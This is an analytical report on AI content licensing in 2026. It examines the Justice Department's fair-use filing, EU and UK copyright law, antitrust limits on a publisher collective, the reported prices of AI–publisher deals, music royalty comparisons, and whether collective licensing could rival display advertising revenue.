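Many ILC members would struggle to enforce even a good claim. The owner of an American work generally can't sue before registering it with the U.S. Copyright Office. Late registration usually rules out statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work and don't require proof of loss. Since 2024, news sites have been able to register a month of updates at once, but a recipe blog may never have registered anything. AI companies therefore face much less legal risk from most of the ILC's members than from the Times.

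### The Justice Department's filing and the reply from Ziff Davis

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told the court in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI that AI training is fair use. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the filing is only advisory and appears to be the U.S. government's first in the AI training cases. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies.

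The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) separates training from outputs and accepts that an output may infringe if it reconstructs a protected work. It argues that training cannot replace an article because it reveals nothing to the public. To challenge Judge Chhabria's theory, the department uses the example of the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that the judge's logic would have made her liable to Hemingway every time she published. The example leaves out the scale that worried the judge, since one writer cannot flood a market.

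The department counts market harm only when it comes from text that copies protected expression. A lost training fee would not qualify under that definition, though the department doesn't discuss such fees when it applies the fourth factor in its filing.

The government argues that a duty to pay could leave the largest technology companies with an oligopoly, because only they might be able to afford licences. It also argues that the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies, because they have published so much, and that American developers would be at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that don't consistently respect U.S. intellectual property. But in a footnote, it takes no position on whether licensing is financially or logistically feasible, and says that publishers can sell access to real-time or paywalled material whatever courts decide about training.

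The department doesn't estimate what licences would cost. Its concern about new companies applies much less to fees set as a share of revenue than to fixed fees. Old media companies would benefit most from payment by volume of text, and less from the ILC's system of payment by use.

The filing does not oppose collectives themselves, and notes that the President has encouraged Congress to consider enabling collective rights systems without addressing when a licence is required. Such a law could make it easier for the ILC to sell licences, but would not oblige anyone to buy them.

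Vivek Shah replied two weeks later in *Ziff Davis CEO* (2026). His company is a plaintiff in the litigation and supported the collective at its launch, so it could gain from both a ruling and a licence. He leaves the legal arguments to lawyers and disputes the economic ones. AI companies have already signed dozens of agreements with publishers, he writes, and the music collectives ASCAP and BMI have rewarded individual creators as well as large companies. He thinks the real barrier to new developers is the cost of computing, on which OpenAI alone expects to spend $750 billion by 2030. American music royalties are less than $20 billion a year, and Shah says that paying publishers a similar amount would be a "rounding error" for AI companies.

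That is an exaggeration. If OpenAI spent the $750 billion evenly over five years, $20 billion would be about 13% of its annual computing bill, and the whole industry would presumably share the cost. Shah is more convincing when he points out that start-ups mostly build on existing models instead of training their own. His figures suggest that the largest companies could afford to pay, but affordability isn't one of the four fair use factors.

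Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, considers the department mostly right. The U.S. Copyright Office was more sympathetic to copyright owners in its May 2025 report, which appeared to endorse a theory like Chhabria's. The department replies that courts owe the Office no deference on this. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the Times's case, can disagree with both.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

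A 2019 EU directive allows anyone, including a company, to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. For online content, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. An RSL file that prohibits training, or permits it only for payment, may therefore have a legal effect in the EU that it lacks in the United States. In November 2025 a Munich court held that this copyright exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. For grounding, press publishers have a separate right over the online use of their articles, which lasts two years and excludes very short extracts.

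UK law is stricter as written. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission, but it can train elsewhere. Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped its main training claim against the developer Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court also held that the finished model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures. A British collective may therefore find few developers who need its licence, even though the law clearly requires one for training in Britain. In late 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, which much of the creative sector opposed.

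### When publishers set a price together

If courts required licences, the ILC would still have to comply with antitrust law. Publishers compete with one another, and competitors who agree on a price normally break U.S. law even if nobody proves that the price was too high. The Justice Department sued the music collectives ASCAP and BMI over this problem, and both accepted settlements in 1941 that still govern them in amended form. Their members may license songs directly, the collectives must offer a licence to anyone who asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree.

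The broadcaster CBS argued that the blanket licences sold by ASCAP and BMI were price-fixing. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that they were not automatically illegal. It reasoned that immediate access to thousands of songs was a different product from permission to use one song, and that no single songwriter could sell it. Courts therefore had to weigh the licences' benefits against any harm to competition. When the case went back to the Second Circuit, CBS lost because it had not proved that buying directly from songwriters was impractical.

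The ILC's licence is also non-exclusive, since members can sign their own deals. The Copyright Clearance Center likewise offers only voluntary, non-exclusive collective licences, as its chief executive, Armstrong, explains in *Copyright + Technology Conference 2025 Keynote Address*. Non-exclusivity gives a buyer an alternative to the collective's price only if dealing with publishers directly is realistic. Boyden's claim that one licence replaces 100,000 deals supports the argument that the ILC sells something no publisher could sell alone, but it also suggests that a buyer couldn't practically assemble the same catalogue through direct deals.

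Non-exclusivity would not protect members who coordinate outside the licence. If they agreed to use Mather's 15% as a minimum for their individual deals, they would be fixing prices. Agreeing to block an AI company's crawlers until it pays would also be legally risky. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The collective in the ten-publisher example earned more because the buyer stood to lose all ten publishers at once, but a joint refusal is much harder to defend than one publisher's own decision to block a crawler.

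The ILC is not bound by a settlement like ASCAP's, so it can set its price more freely, but it is less certain that the price is legal. An AI company that thought the fee too high could bring an antitrust suit, and a settlement might give a judge the power to set the rate. Judges who set music fees look closely at comparable deals, so a judge setting the ILC's rate would probably give more weight to contracts that AI companies had already signed than to a percentage from an economic model.

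## What AI companies and music services pay for content now

A judge looking for comparable AI contracts would find few with a public price. Most parties keep their terms confidential, and the sums that become public usually come from earnings calls or people close to the talks.

Two important deals became public only in November 2026, and neither price was disclosed. Anthropic signed a licence with the Associated Press just before the midterm elections, and Claude used it to answer questions about polling data on election night. Ehsan (2026), citing Adweek, reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that Anthropic had never before paid a digital news publisher for content. Shortly before he left, Condé Nast's chief executive told about 5,000 people at an internal meeting that the company had a multi-year agreement with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI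 licensing deal with Meta*).

Older deals have at least an approximate price. *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (Leidig and Hyde) gives the reported price of the deal between Google and Reddit, and the other prices come from Digital Content Next and Davies.

| Buyer and seller | Reported recurring payment |
|---|---|
| Google and Reddit | $60 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp | $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year |
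| Meta and News Corp | up to $50 million a year for three years |
| Amazon and The New York Times | about $20 million a year |
| OpenAI and People Inc. | at least $16 million a year |
| Anthropic and the Associated Press | undisclosed |
| Meta and Condé Nast | undisclosed |

The five known prices add up to a little under $200 million a year, not all of it in cash. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp partly in credits for its own technology.

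Some other published sums can be mistaken for AI fees. People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which includes money from Apple News. The New York Times's deal with Google, worth about $100 million, dates from early 2023 and covered several kinds of cooperation.

Even News Corp's two deals bring in at most $100 million a year, about 1% of its revenue at the current rate. But almost all of that is profit, because the articles already exist. Rob Kelly, who writes the newsletter Media & the Machine and keeps a list of AI licensing deals, ran a magazine company's licensing business in the 1990s. It earned $2 million a year with $200,000 in costs. Because licensing adds so little cost, a publisher may accept a price far below what its content is worth to the buyer.

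### Where the $2.9 billion figure comes from

Kohl gives a much larger total in *On Neutral Ground*, writing without a source that AI companies committed an estimated $2.9 billion in licensing fees in 2025. The figure almost certainly comes from Kelly's Media & the Machine article *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, which estimates the total at $2.92 billion. Kelly's estimate is the value, over several years, of deals that AI companies had signed by 28 January 2025, so it can't be the amount they paid or committed during 2025.

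Kelly had price estimates for 16 deals, which averaged $24.02 million a year. He multiplied that average by the 34 deals he knew of to get $816.7 million for 2024, then multiplied that by an average deal length of 3.5 years, which he took from only six deals. The result is $2.86 billion, slightly below his total, but an average slightly above 3.5 before rounding would explain the difference.

The 16 deals with price estimates come to about $384 million a year. More than half of the annual total therefore comes from assuming that the other 18 deals were just as large. They were probably smaller, since reporters and investors take more interest in big contracts. The method also counts a full year of payments for every deal, although News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024. Kelly acknowledges most of this, saying that his average is probably a bit high and that his list of deals is clearly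 too short.

The number has kept changing as people have repeated it. In August 2026 Purcell cited roughly $3 billion across 50-odd deals since 2023, "by one count". This may be the same estimate applied to a longer list of deals.

There doesn't seem to be a more reliable total for 2025 or 2026. By September 2026 Kelly had logged 99 deals. At his earlier average per deal, they would be worth about $2.4 billion a year. That calculation has all the faults of the first one and also assumes that no early deal has expired.

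Private deals are the biggest unknown. According to Media & the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a former dealmaker at Meta told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Kelly's list had 91 entries at the time, which would mean at least 4,550 private deals. These can't be nearly as large as the public ones, because at $24 million a year each they would cost $109 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

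### Settlements

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, to settle claims over pirated books. This should not be counted in any total of licence fees, because the settlement covered the company's past conduct and did not license the books for future models.

Treating the settlement as a fee would also give absurd percentages. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which was more than 100% of its $1.4 billion revenue for that quarter. A year later, its quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the same settlement would have been about 9% of it.

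Some agreements are harder to classify. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal in June 2026. Whatever OpenAI pays is presumably partly for content and partly for dropping the case. Kelly expects the New York Times to settle with OpenAI too, in return for being able to sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers. If he is right, the licence fee will be only part of what the Times receives.

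### Payments as a share of revenue

To compare these payments with Mather's 15% to 35%, one needs the payer's revenue from AI, which limits the comparison to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. If the Associated Press charged as much as Amazon pays The New York Times, its fee would be 0.03% of that revenue, though the fee is only a guess.

OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was probably between $32 billion and $54 billion in early July 2026. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion at that time. Anthropic's share was probably between $46 billion, based on its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, and $68 billion, based on its third quarter. Subtracting that share from the total gives the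 range for OpenAI.

OpenAI's spending on licences is also uncertain. Kelly counted 24 public deals in June, while Digital Content Next says about 35 publishers have agreements.

| Assumed payments by OpenAI | Annual total | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and People Inc. only | $66 million | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 24 deals at Kelly's average price | $576 million | 1.1% to 1.8% |
| 35 deals at Kelly's average price | $841 million | 1.6% to 2.6% |

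OpenAI probably pays between a fraction of 1% and 3% of its revenue for content under public deals. At Mather's lowest figure, it would pay $4.8 billion to $8.1 billion a year.

A defender of the estimate could reply that 35 publishers own only a small part of the content that OpenAI uses. If they owned a tenth of it by value, paying everyone at the same rate would multiply the bill by ten, and 2.6% would become 26%. But OpenAI presumably began with the publishers whose content it most wanted or whose lawsuits it most feared, so it would probably pay the rest at a lower rate. The present rate also doesn't show what buyers would pay if they could no longer copy most pages for free.

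A flat fee becomes a smaller percentage of an AI company's revenue as that revenue grows. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 12 times what it had been a year before. A publisher that had signed for a fixed sum equal to 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 would now be getting 0.1%. This is a good reason for the ILC to ask for a share of revenue, however large that share should be.

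### From flat fees to payment by use

In most early deals, a publisher gave an AI company access to its archive and new articles for several years for a fixed amount. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* describes agreements from 2025 that typically let companies train models on the content. People Inc.'s agreement with Meta is still of this kind, and one of its executives called it an "all-you-can-eat" deal.

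Kelly's record shows the purpose of deals changing. The vast majority included training in 2024, but by September 2026 training was the emphasis in only 40% to 50% of them. Deals involving live access to content or credit for it rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and Kelly projected 34 for 2026. News publishers account for 48 of the 91 deals on his June list, compared with 16 for music and audio, which is consistent with buyers wanting new information every day.

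Whether the market is growing depends on which deals are counted. Kelly sees it accelerating, with 28 deals in 2024, a dip in 2025 and a projected 36 in 2026. Pachal reports a publishing executive's remark that talks with AI companies have all but stopped. Both could be right, because Kelly's list includes agreements such as Yelp's with OpenAI, which puts a button for requesting a quote inside the answer, so that someone who asks about plumbers can become a customer lead for Yelp. More deals of that kind would give newspapers little reason to expect payments like News Corp's.

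Companies that wanted more flexible pricing than a flat fee first tried charging for each crawler visit. TollBit, a startup, built a system that blocks crawlers unless their operators pay the site's price, and Cloudflare added a similar one in 2025. In July 2026 Cloudflare switched to charging when content contributes to an answer.

The switch matters because AI systems fetch far more than they use. The research firm AirOps studied more than 548,000 pages and found that about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. If a tool fetches 1,000 pages at a tenth of a cent each and uses 150 of them, payment by crawl spreads $1 across all 1,000. Spending the same $1 under payment by use would mean paying about two thirds of a cent for each of the 150 and nothing for the other 850, though some of those may have helped. Pachal cites an analysis of 1.4 million prompts in which ChatGPT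 relied heavily on Reddit for background on a subject but rarely credited it.

Google's version is the least transparent. Its "AI contribution pilot" pays a publisher when content contributes "significantly" to an answer in Gemini or in Google's AI search features. The publisher sees a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, but no explanation of it, so it can't check whether the price is fair. It can leave the pilot at any time. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and that small and mid-sized ones have shown more interest than large ones.

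Microsoft's marketplace began with eight invited publishers. The company is working on prices that reflect the "demonstrated value" of content, but Kohl objects that a buyer should not measure what it owes. A collective could address this objection by auditing the buyer's records, since a single small publisher has no power to demand an audit.

The startup ProRata splits its revenue equally with publishers, a rate well above Mather's range. Its partners include the Financial Times and The Atlantic. But Kelly said in September that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money (The Media Copilot). A high percentage also pays little if the company's revenue is small. If a company made $2 million a year, half of that would be less than People Inc. gets from OpenAI in a month.

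None of these programmes can be used to check the 15% to 35% range. Google and Microsoft have not published their payments as a share of revenue, ProRata has little revenue to share, and Yahoo's rate under the ILC licence is secret.

### Publishers who receive nothing

Most publishers have no deal. Brookings describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, non-English publishers and specialist outlets as "effectively absent" from the market. Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* calls those who go unpaid an "uncompensated majority". The underlying research drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing startups. Interviews can't produce an exact percentage, but the number of deals also suggests that most publishers have none. OpenAI has deals with about 35 publishers and Perplexity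 with about 20, compared with the 3,000 brands, owners and platforms behind the ILC.

According to the legal scholar Mark Lemley in Stanford Law School's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026), licences for training go mostly to famous news sources or to companies such as Getty Images that can supply a great deal of content at once. A mid-sized independent publisher has neither advantage. Purcell thinks that such a publisher could get low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at best, and that AI companies aren't approaching it.

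He also calculated what his own archive would sell for at a scraper's prices. Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites, lists news articles at $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each. Man of Many has spent millions of dollars publishing more than 10,000 articles over 13 years, and at that price they would sell for about $25. But the scraper's price reflects the cost of copying a page, not what the page adds to an AI product. What Amazon pays The New York Times each year would buy 20 billion pages at a tenth of a cent each, far more than the Times has. Amazon must be paying for something a scraper doesn't sell, such as permission or reliable access to each day's news.

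Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, cites an estimate that the market for reselling scraped content is worth about $1 billion, very little of which reaches publishers. That market is larger than Kelly's estimate of all licence fees in 2024. This suggests that some of the willingness to pay that a collective hopes to find already exists, but the money goes to middlemen.

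The number of publishers active in AI licensing will almost double in 2026, according to a forecast in a British report summarised in Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026). The summary doesn't give the starting number, and Copyright Agency, as a licensing body, would benefit from a growing market.

Publishers with deals have also lost part of what they bargained for, because readers now click links in AI answers less often. Their click-through rate fell from 8.8% to 1.3% during 2025, according to Digital Content Next, while the rate for publishers without deals fell from 0.8% to 0.27%.

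### What music services pay

Spotify, which Leeds uses as a comparison, says that about two thirds of its music revenue goes to rights holders, roughly twice Mather's upper figure. In 2024 it paid them $10 billion, or about 59% of its total revenue, which also includes podcasts.

That money covers two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of judges that sets rates under U.S. law, fixed the headline rate for songs in 2026 at 15.3% of a streaming service's revenue, though alternative formulas can raise the amount owed. Payments for recordings make up most of the rest, about half of Spotify's music revenue.

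Radio pays much less. American AM and FM stations pay nothing for recordings, because federal law exempts them, but they do pay songwriters and music publishers. Under agreements that ran to 2021, a commercial music station paid 1.73% of its revenue to ASCAP and 1.78% to BMI, about 3.5% together, and rates have risen somewhat since. Satellite radio is not exempt, and SiriusXM pays 15.5% of its qualifying revenue for recordings, a rate that runs through 2027.

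| Service in the United States | Share of revenue for recordings | Share of revenue for songs |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand streaming (Spotify) | about 50% | about 15% |
| Satellite radio (SiriusXM) | 15.5% | paid separately |
| AM and FM radio | 0% | about 3.5% to ASCAP and BMI |

Record companies therefore receive about half of Spotify's revenue, 15.5% of SiriusXM's and nothing from FM stations for the same recordings, because their legal rights differ in each case. They can withdraw their catalogues from Spotify, which gives them bargaining power. They can't refuse SiriusXM, which has a statutory licence, and they have no right to charge FM stations. An AI company that needed no permission to use publishers' content would be in much the same position as an FM station. Mather's range would be more plausible if publishers could refuse AI companies as record companies can refuse Spotify.

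What a percentage royalty yields also depends on which revenue counts. In 2024 Spotify began to treat its main U.S. subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks. Part of each subscriber's payment then no longer counted as music revenue, so songwriters earned less even though the stated royalty percentage had not fallen. A collective that licensed ChatGPT would have to decide how much of a subscription counts as payment for answers and how much for coding or generating images.

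Even with equally strong rights, publishers would probably get a smaller share than record companies do. Spotify plays whole recordings, and a listener who asks for a Beatles song will not accept another band's. If every record company withdrew its catalogue, Spotify would have almost nothing to sell. If publishers withdrew theirs, a general AI product would lose some answers about current events but could still write code, translate a letter or summarise a document the user supplies. It can also get an election result from one newspaper when another refuses. ProRata's answer tool uses licensed publications, so its dependence on suppliers is closer to Spotify's, which may be why it offers them half.

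Computing is also a heavier cost for AI companies than for music services. Sending someone a song takes very little computing, so Spotify can pay out most of its revenue and stay in business. Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter to earn $17 billion, and a surge in computing costs pushed it into an operating loss. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme, it had an operating profit of about $2.6 billion, or 15% of revenue. Unless Anthropic had raised its prices or cut its other costs, a content fee at the bottom of Mather's range would have taken all of that profit. A fee at the top would have come to about $6 billion.

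## From a share of revenue to a market larger than display advertising

U.S. display advertising revenue was $81.6 billion in 2025, up 9.8% from the year before, according to the *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade body for online advertising. The accounting firm PwC compiles the report from public data and a survey of companies that sell ads. Display includes banners, sponsorships, native ads that imitate the content around them, and interactive "rich media" ads, but not commercials in video players.

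Collective licensing would pass that total within three years only if AI revenue multiplied by the licence rate exceeded $81.6 billion a year by then.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Mather started from what Guaglione calls the "current annual revenue" of OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the companies are growing so fast, that phrase could refer to very different sums. Anthropic published its accounts before it listed its shares in November. Its revenue in the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company research firm, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or $68 billion annualized, and estimates that annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. A 15% share would give publishers about $5 billion, $10 billion or $12 billion a year, depending on the figure.

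OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks. It told investors that third-quarter revenue had risen by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is $40 billion annualized. But the company's own annualized figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

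The gap between $40 billion and $50 billion is partly due to how the figures are calculated. Companies typically annualize by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it annualizes. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company adds the money from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. The result is a forecast that customers will keep spending at their recent rate, while the display total is what advertisers spent over a full year.

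The two companies' third-quarter revenue comes to $108 billion annualized, and their latest annualized figures total $130 billion. The table applies Mather's range to both.

| | At 15% of revenue | At 35% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Licence income on $108 billion | $16 billion | $38 billion |
| Licence income on $130 billion | $20 billion | $46 billion |
| AI revenue needed to match display in 2025 | $544 billion | $233 billion |
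| Yearly growth needed for three years, from $108 billion | 72% | 29% |
| Yearly growth needed for three years, from $130 billion | 61% | 21% |

These figures are a reconstruction, since Mather's growth assumption is not public. They also assume that both companies pay the collective on all their revenue. If Anthropic alone signed, its third-quarter rate of revenue would have to grow by 51% a year to match display at 35%.

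Whether the projection comes true depends heavily on the licensing rate. If revenue grew from $108 billion by 50% a year, licensing would bring in $127 billion at the top of the range, which is more than display advertising, and $55 billion at the bottom, which is well short of it. Licensing would pass display at every rate in the range if revenue doubled each year, but at none of them if revenue grew by 25% a year.

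If display advertising keeps growing at 9.8% a year, it will be worth about $119 billion in 2029, which would make it harder for licensing to match. Revenue would have to grow from $108 billion by 46% a year at the top licensing rate, or by 94% a year at the bottom rate.

### How fast revenue is growing

Even growth of 72% a year looks modest compared with the recent past. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It earned more than seven times the 2025 total in the first nine months of 2026.

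But Anthropic's growth is slowing. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue rose by 23% between July and October, from $65 billion to $80 billion. That is still faster than the lower rate of 72% a year, which works out to about 14% a quarter, but the margin is not wide given that the company has to sustain that rate for twelve quarters, until 2029.

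OpenAI has slowed much more abruptly. Its annualized revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below what the company had expected. In October it was forecasting $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Landymore (2026) writes instead, in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, that the $50 billion reported in October was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before. Either way, licence fees on the missing $20 billion would be $3 billion to $7 billion a year at Mather's rates.

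Two flat months are not enough to predict what happens over three years. OpenAI's sales had jumped by nearly half in the quarter before, and Forlini reports that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in that quarter. The plateau followed a poorly received model, and a better one could end it. Still, the plateau shows how risky it is to project a recent quarter's growth to 2029.

If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to supply all the growth. For licensing at 35% of revenue to match display advertising, Anthropic would need revenue of about $183 billion a year, or 2.3 times Sacra's estimate for October. At 15%, it would need about $494 billion, or six times that estimate.

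A percentage fee also exposes publishers to price wars. Nolan reports that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With a fee of 15% to 35% of revenue, publishers would have lost $90 million to $210 million in one quarter, even though customers were using the models more.

The fee could slow the growth that the projection depends on, so multiplying a revenue forecast made without the fee by the fee rate could overstate the market. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). A 15% licence fee would have added $1.5 billion to that loss, and a 35% fee $3.5 billion. OpenAI would probably try to recover some of the fee by raising prices, and some customers would leave for a cheaper model.

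### Which revenue should count

Most of the money in the calculation comes from products very different from an AI search engine. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls the company's coding tool, Claude Code, the biggest driver of its growth. OpenAI's president says that company also now makes most of its sales to businesses.

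Suppose a company pays Anthropic $1,000 to repair its payroll software. The model doesn't need to retrieve any newspaper articles to do the work, so a licence for grounding would have little claim on the $1,000. Publishers can answer that the model learned to understand the company's instructions from billions of pages of ordinary writing, and learned some of its programming from forums and manuals. But that is a claim about training, which American trial judges have so far mostly let generative AI developers do for free.

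The ILC's agreement with Yahoo suggests a much narrower base, since the fee probably depends on what advertisers spend. OpenAI's advertising business has grown to about $3 billion annualized, or 6% of its revenue, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). If the collective charged OpenAI 15% to 35% of its advertising revenue, it would receive between $450 million and about $1 billion a year. Anthropic sells no advertising, so it would pay nothing. The collective would ask both companies for a broader base, but it can't cite the Yahoo contract as a precedent.

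The display figure covers only the United States, but about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from other countries, according to a brief item on a Chinese financial site, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If the same were true of OpenAI, the two companies' American revenue would be about $72 billion annualized. That revenue would have to grow by 48% a year for licence income to match display advertising at the top rate, and by 96% a year at the bottom rate. There is a good argument for counting foreign revenue, since the collective has members outside the United States and an American publisher's article can help answer a question asked abroad. But worldwide licence income should then be compared with worldwide display advertising, which is larger than the American figure.

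Part of the revenue also goes to other companies. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which resell its models to their cloud customers. Anthropic counts the full price of those sales as revenue and records the partner's cut as a marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If partners kept 20%, which is only a guess, and still handled 47% of sales, they would receive about $6 billion of Anthropic's $68 billion.

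A similar problem arises when one AI product is built on another. A legal research service might charge a customer $20 and pay Anthropic $10 of it to use Claude. If both companies owe the collective 15% of their revenue, it collects $3 from the service and $1.50 from Anthropic, or 22.5% of what the customer paid. To avoid charging twice on the same $10, the collective would have to let the service deduct what it pays Anthropic, or exempt one of the two companies.

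Adding Google would change the total more than any of these corrections. U.S. search advertising earned $114.2 billion in 2025, and the leading search engines now show AI answers among their results. If all of that counted as AI revenue, the base would rise from $130 billion to $244 billion, and a 35% share would be $85 billion. Licensing would then exceed display advertising without any growth. But a shoe company that buys an ad on searches for running shoes is not paying for journalism, and it would have bought the same ad before AI answers existed. It might be fairer to count only the ads shown beside AI answers, but there is no public total for them.

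Meta is even harder to assess because it uses AI to choose which posts and ads people see, so in a loose sense AI contributes to nearly all its revenue. Publishers' articles probably contribute very little to that revenue, and the strongest case for charging Meta concerns its chatbot and the models behind it.

### If only part of the revenue depends on publishers

All these choices can be reduced to one number, the share of AI revenue on which publishers could reasonably charge. The next table starts from $108 billion and shows the effect of lowering that share, using illustrative shares rather than estimates.

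| Share of revenue that counts | Licence income now, at 15% to 35% | Yearly growth needed at 35% | Yearly growth needed at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $16 billion to $38 billion | 29% | 72% |
| 50% | $8 billion to $19 billion | 63% | 116% |
| 25% | $4 billion to $9 billion | 105% | 172% |
| 10% | $2 billion to $4 billion | 179% | 270% |

Even at the top rate, AI revenue has to more than double every year if a quarter of it counts. If a tenth counts, AI revenue has to reach $2.3 trillion by 2029. Even $2 billion a year would be about ten times what the deals with public prices pay now.

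The discount in these rows could come off the rate instead of the revenue base, and the arithmetic would be the same. Mather's 15% to 35% may be an average over everything that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A share calculated from scaling laws probably would be, because the formula describes a whole model and not a particular product. In that case, the range already allows for the low value of news to a coding tool, so all the revenue should count, and discounting it would apply the same discount twice. But the percentage would then cover all the training data, including text that the ILC's members don't own, so the rate would have to be discounted instead.

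The mix of products may also change, which a forecast of total revenue doesn't show. Total revenue could reach $544 billion by 2029 while the part that depends on publishers barely grows, if most of the growth comes from AI agents that write software and process invoices. Publishers would have a claim on much more of it if the growth came from AI search and advertising.

### Who earns the display money

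The comparison with display advertising suggests that AI licensing could replace the advertising publishers are losing, although publishers receive only a small part of display revenue.

The ten largest sellers earned 84.1% of all U.S. internet advertising revenue in 2025, up from 80.8% a year earlier. IAB does not name them or give a separate figure for display. If display revenue were split the same way, all other companies would have earned about $13 billion from it, and those outside the top 25 about $6 billion. These figures may understate what publishers receive, since an advertising platform such as Google passes on part of what it collects for ads on other people's sites.

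Advertisers spent $117.7 billion on social media in 2025. IAB does not treat social media as a separate format, so that money must be counted under other formats, presumably mostly display and video. All video advertising, including ads on streaming television, totaled $78 billion. Even if all of that had gone to social media, close to $40 billion of social advertising would remain, most of it probably display. So about half of the display market, and possibly more, belongs to companies like Meta.

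Display advertising can grow even when publishers' advertising revenue falls. IAB attributes most of display's growth in 2025 to automated buying and to commerce media, which includes the ads that retailers sell on their own shopping sites. That year, combined print and online advertising in newspapers and consumer magazines fell by 3.5%.

This makes the projection more ambitious than it sounds. If collective licensing brought in $81.6 billion and most of it went to publishers, they would receive about six times the $13 billion that everyone outside the top ten may earn from display advertising, the business they are losing.

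It also means a much smaller claim would be enough for many publishers. Replacing all of that $13 billion would take 12% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now, which is below the bottom of Mather's range and requires no growth. Even that would be very hard to get from two companies whose known deals cost them a few percent of revenue at most. But a publisher deciding whether to join the collective would learn more from this comparison than from a comparison with a market where Meta is among the biggest sellers.

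### The earlier claim of $100 billion

In April, Boyden described AI licensing as a $100 billion opportunity. According to Veseling's account of the webinar, he gave no calculation for the figure, saying only that spending on AI was exploding while the publishing economy of the open web had stayed flat. He also did not say whether he meant $100 billion a year or a total over several years.

As an annual figure, it was far more than the industry could have paid at the time. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just passed $30 billion, and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, calculated from its third-quarter growth, was about $27 billion annualized. Boyden's figure exceeded the two companies' combined revenue, which was less than $60 billion a year.

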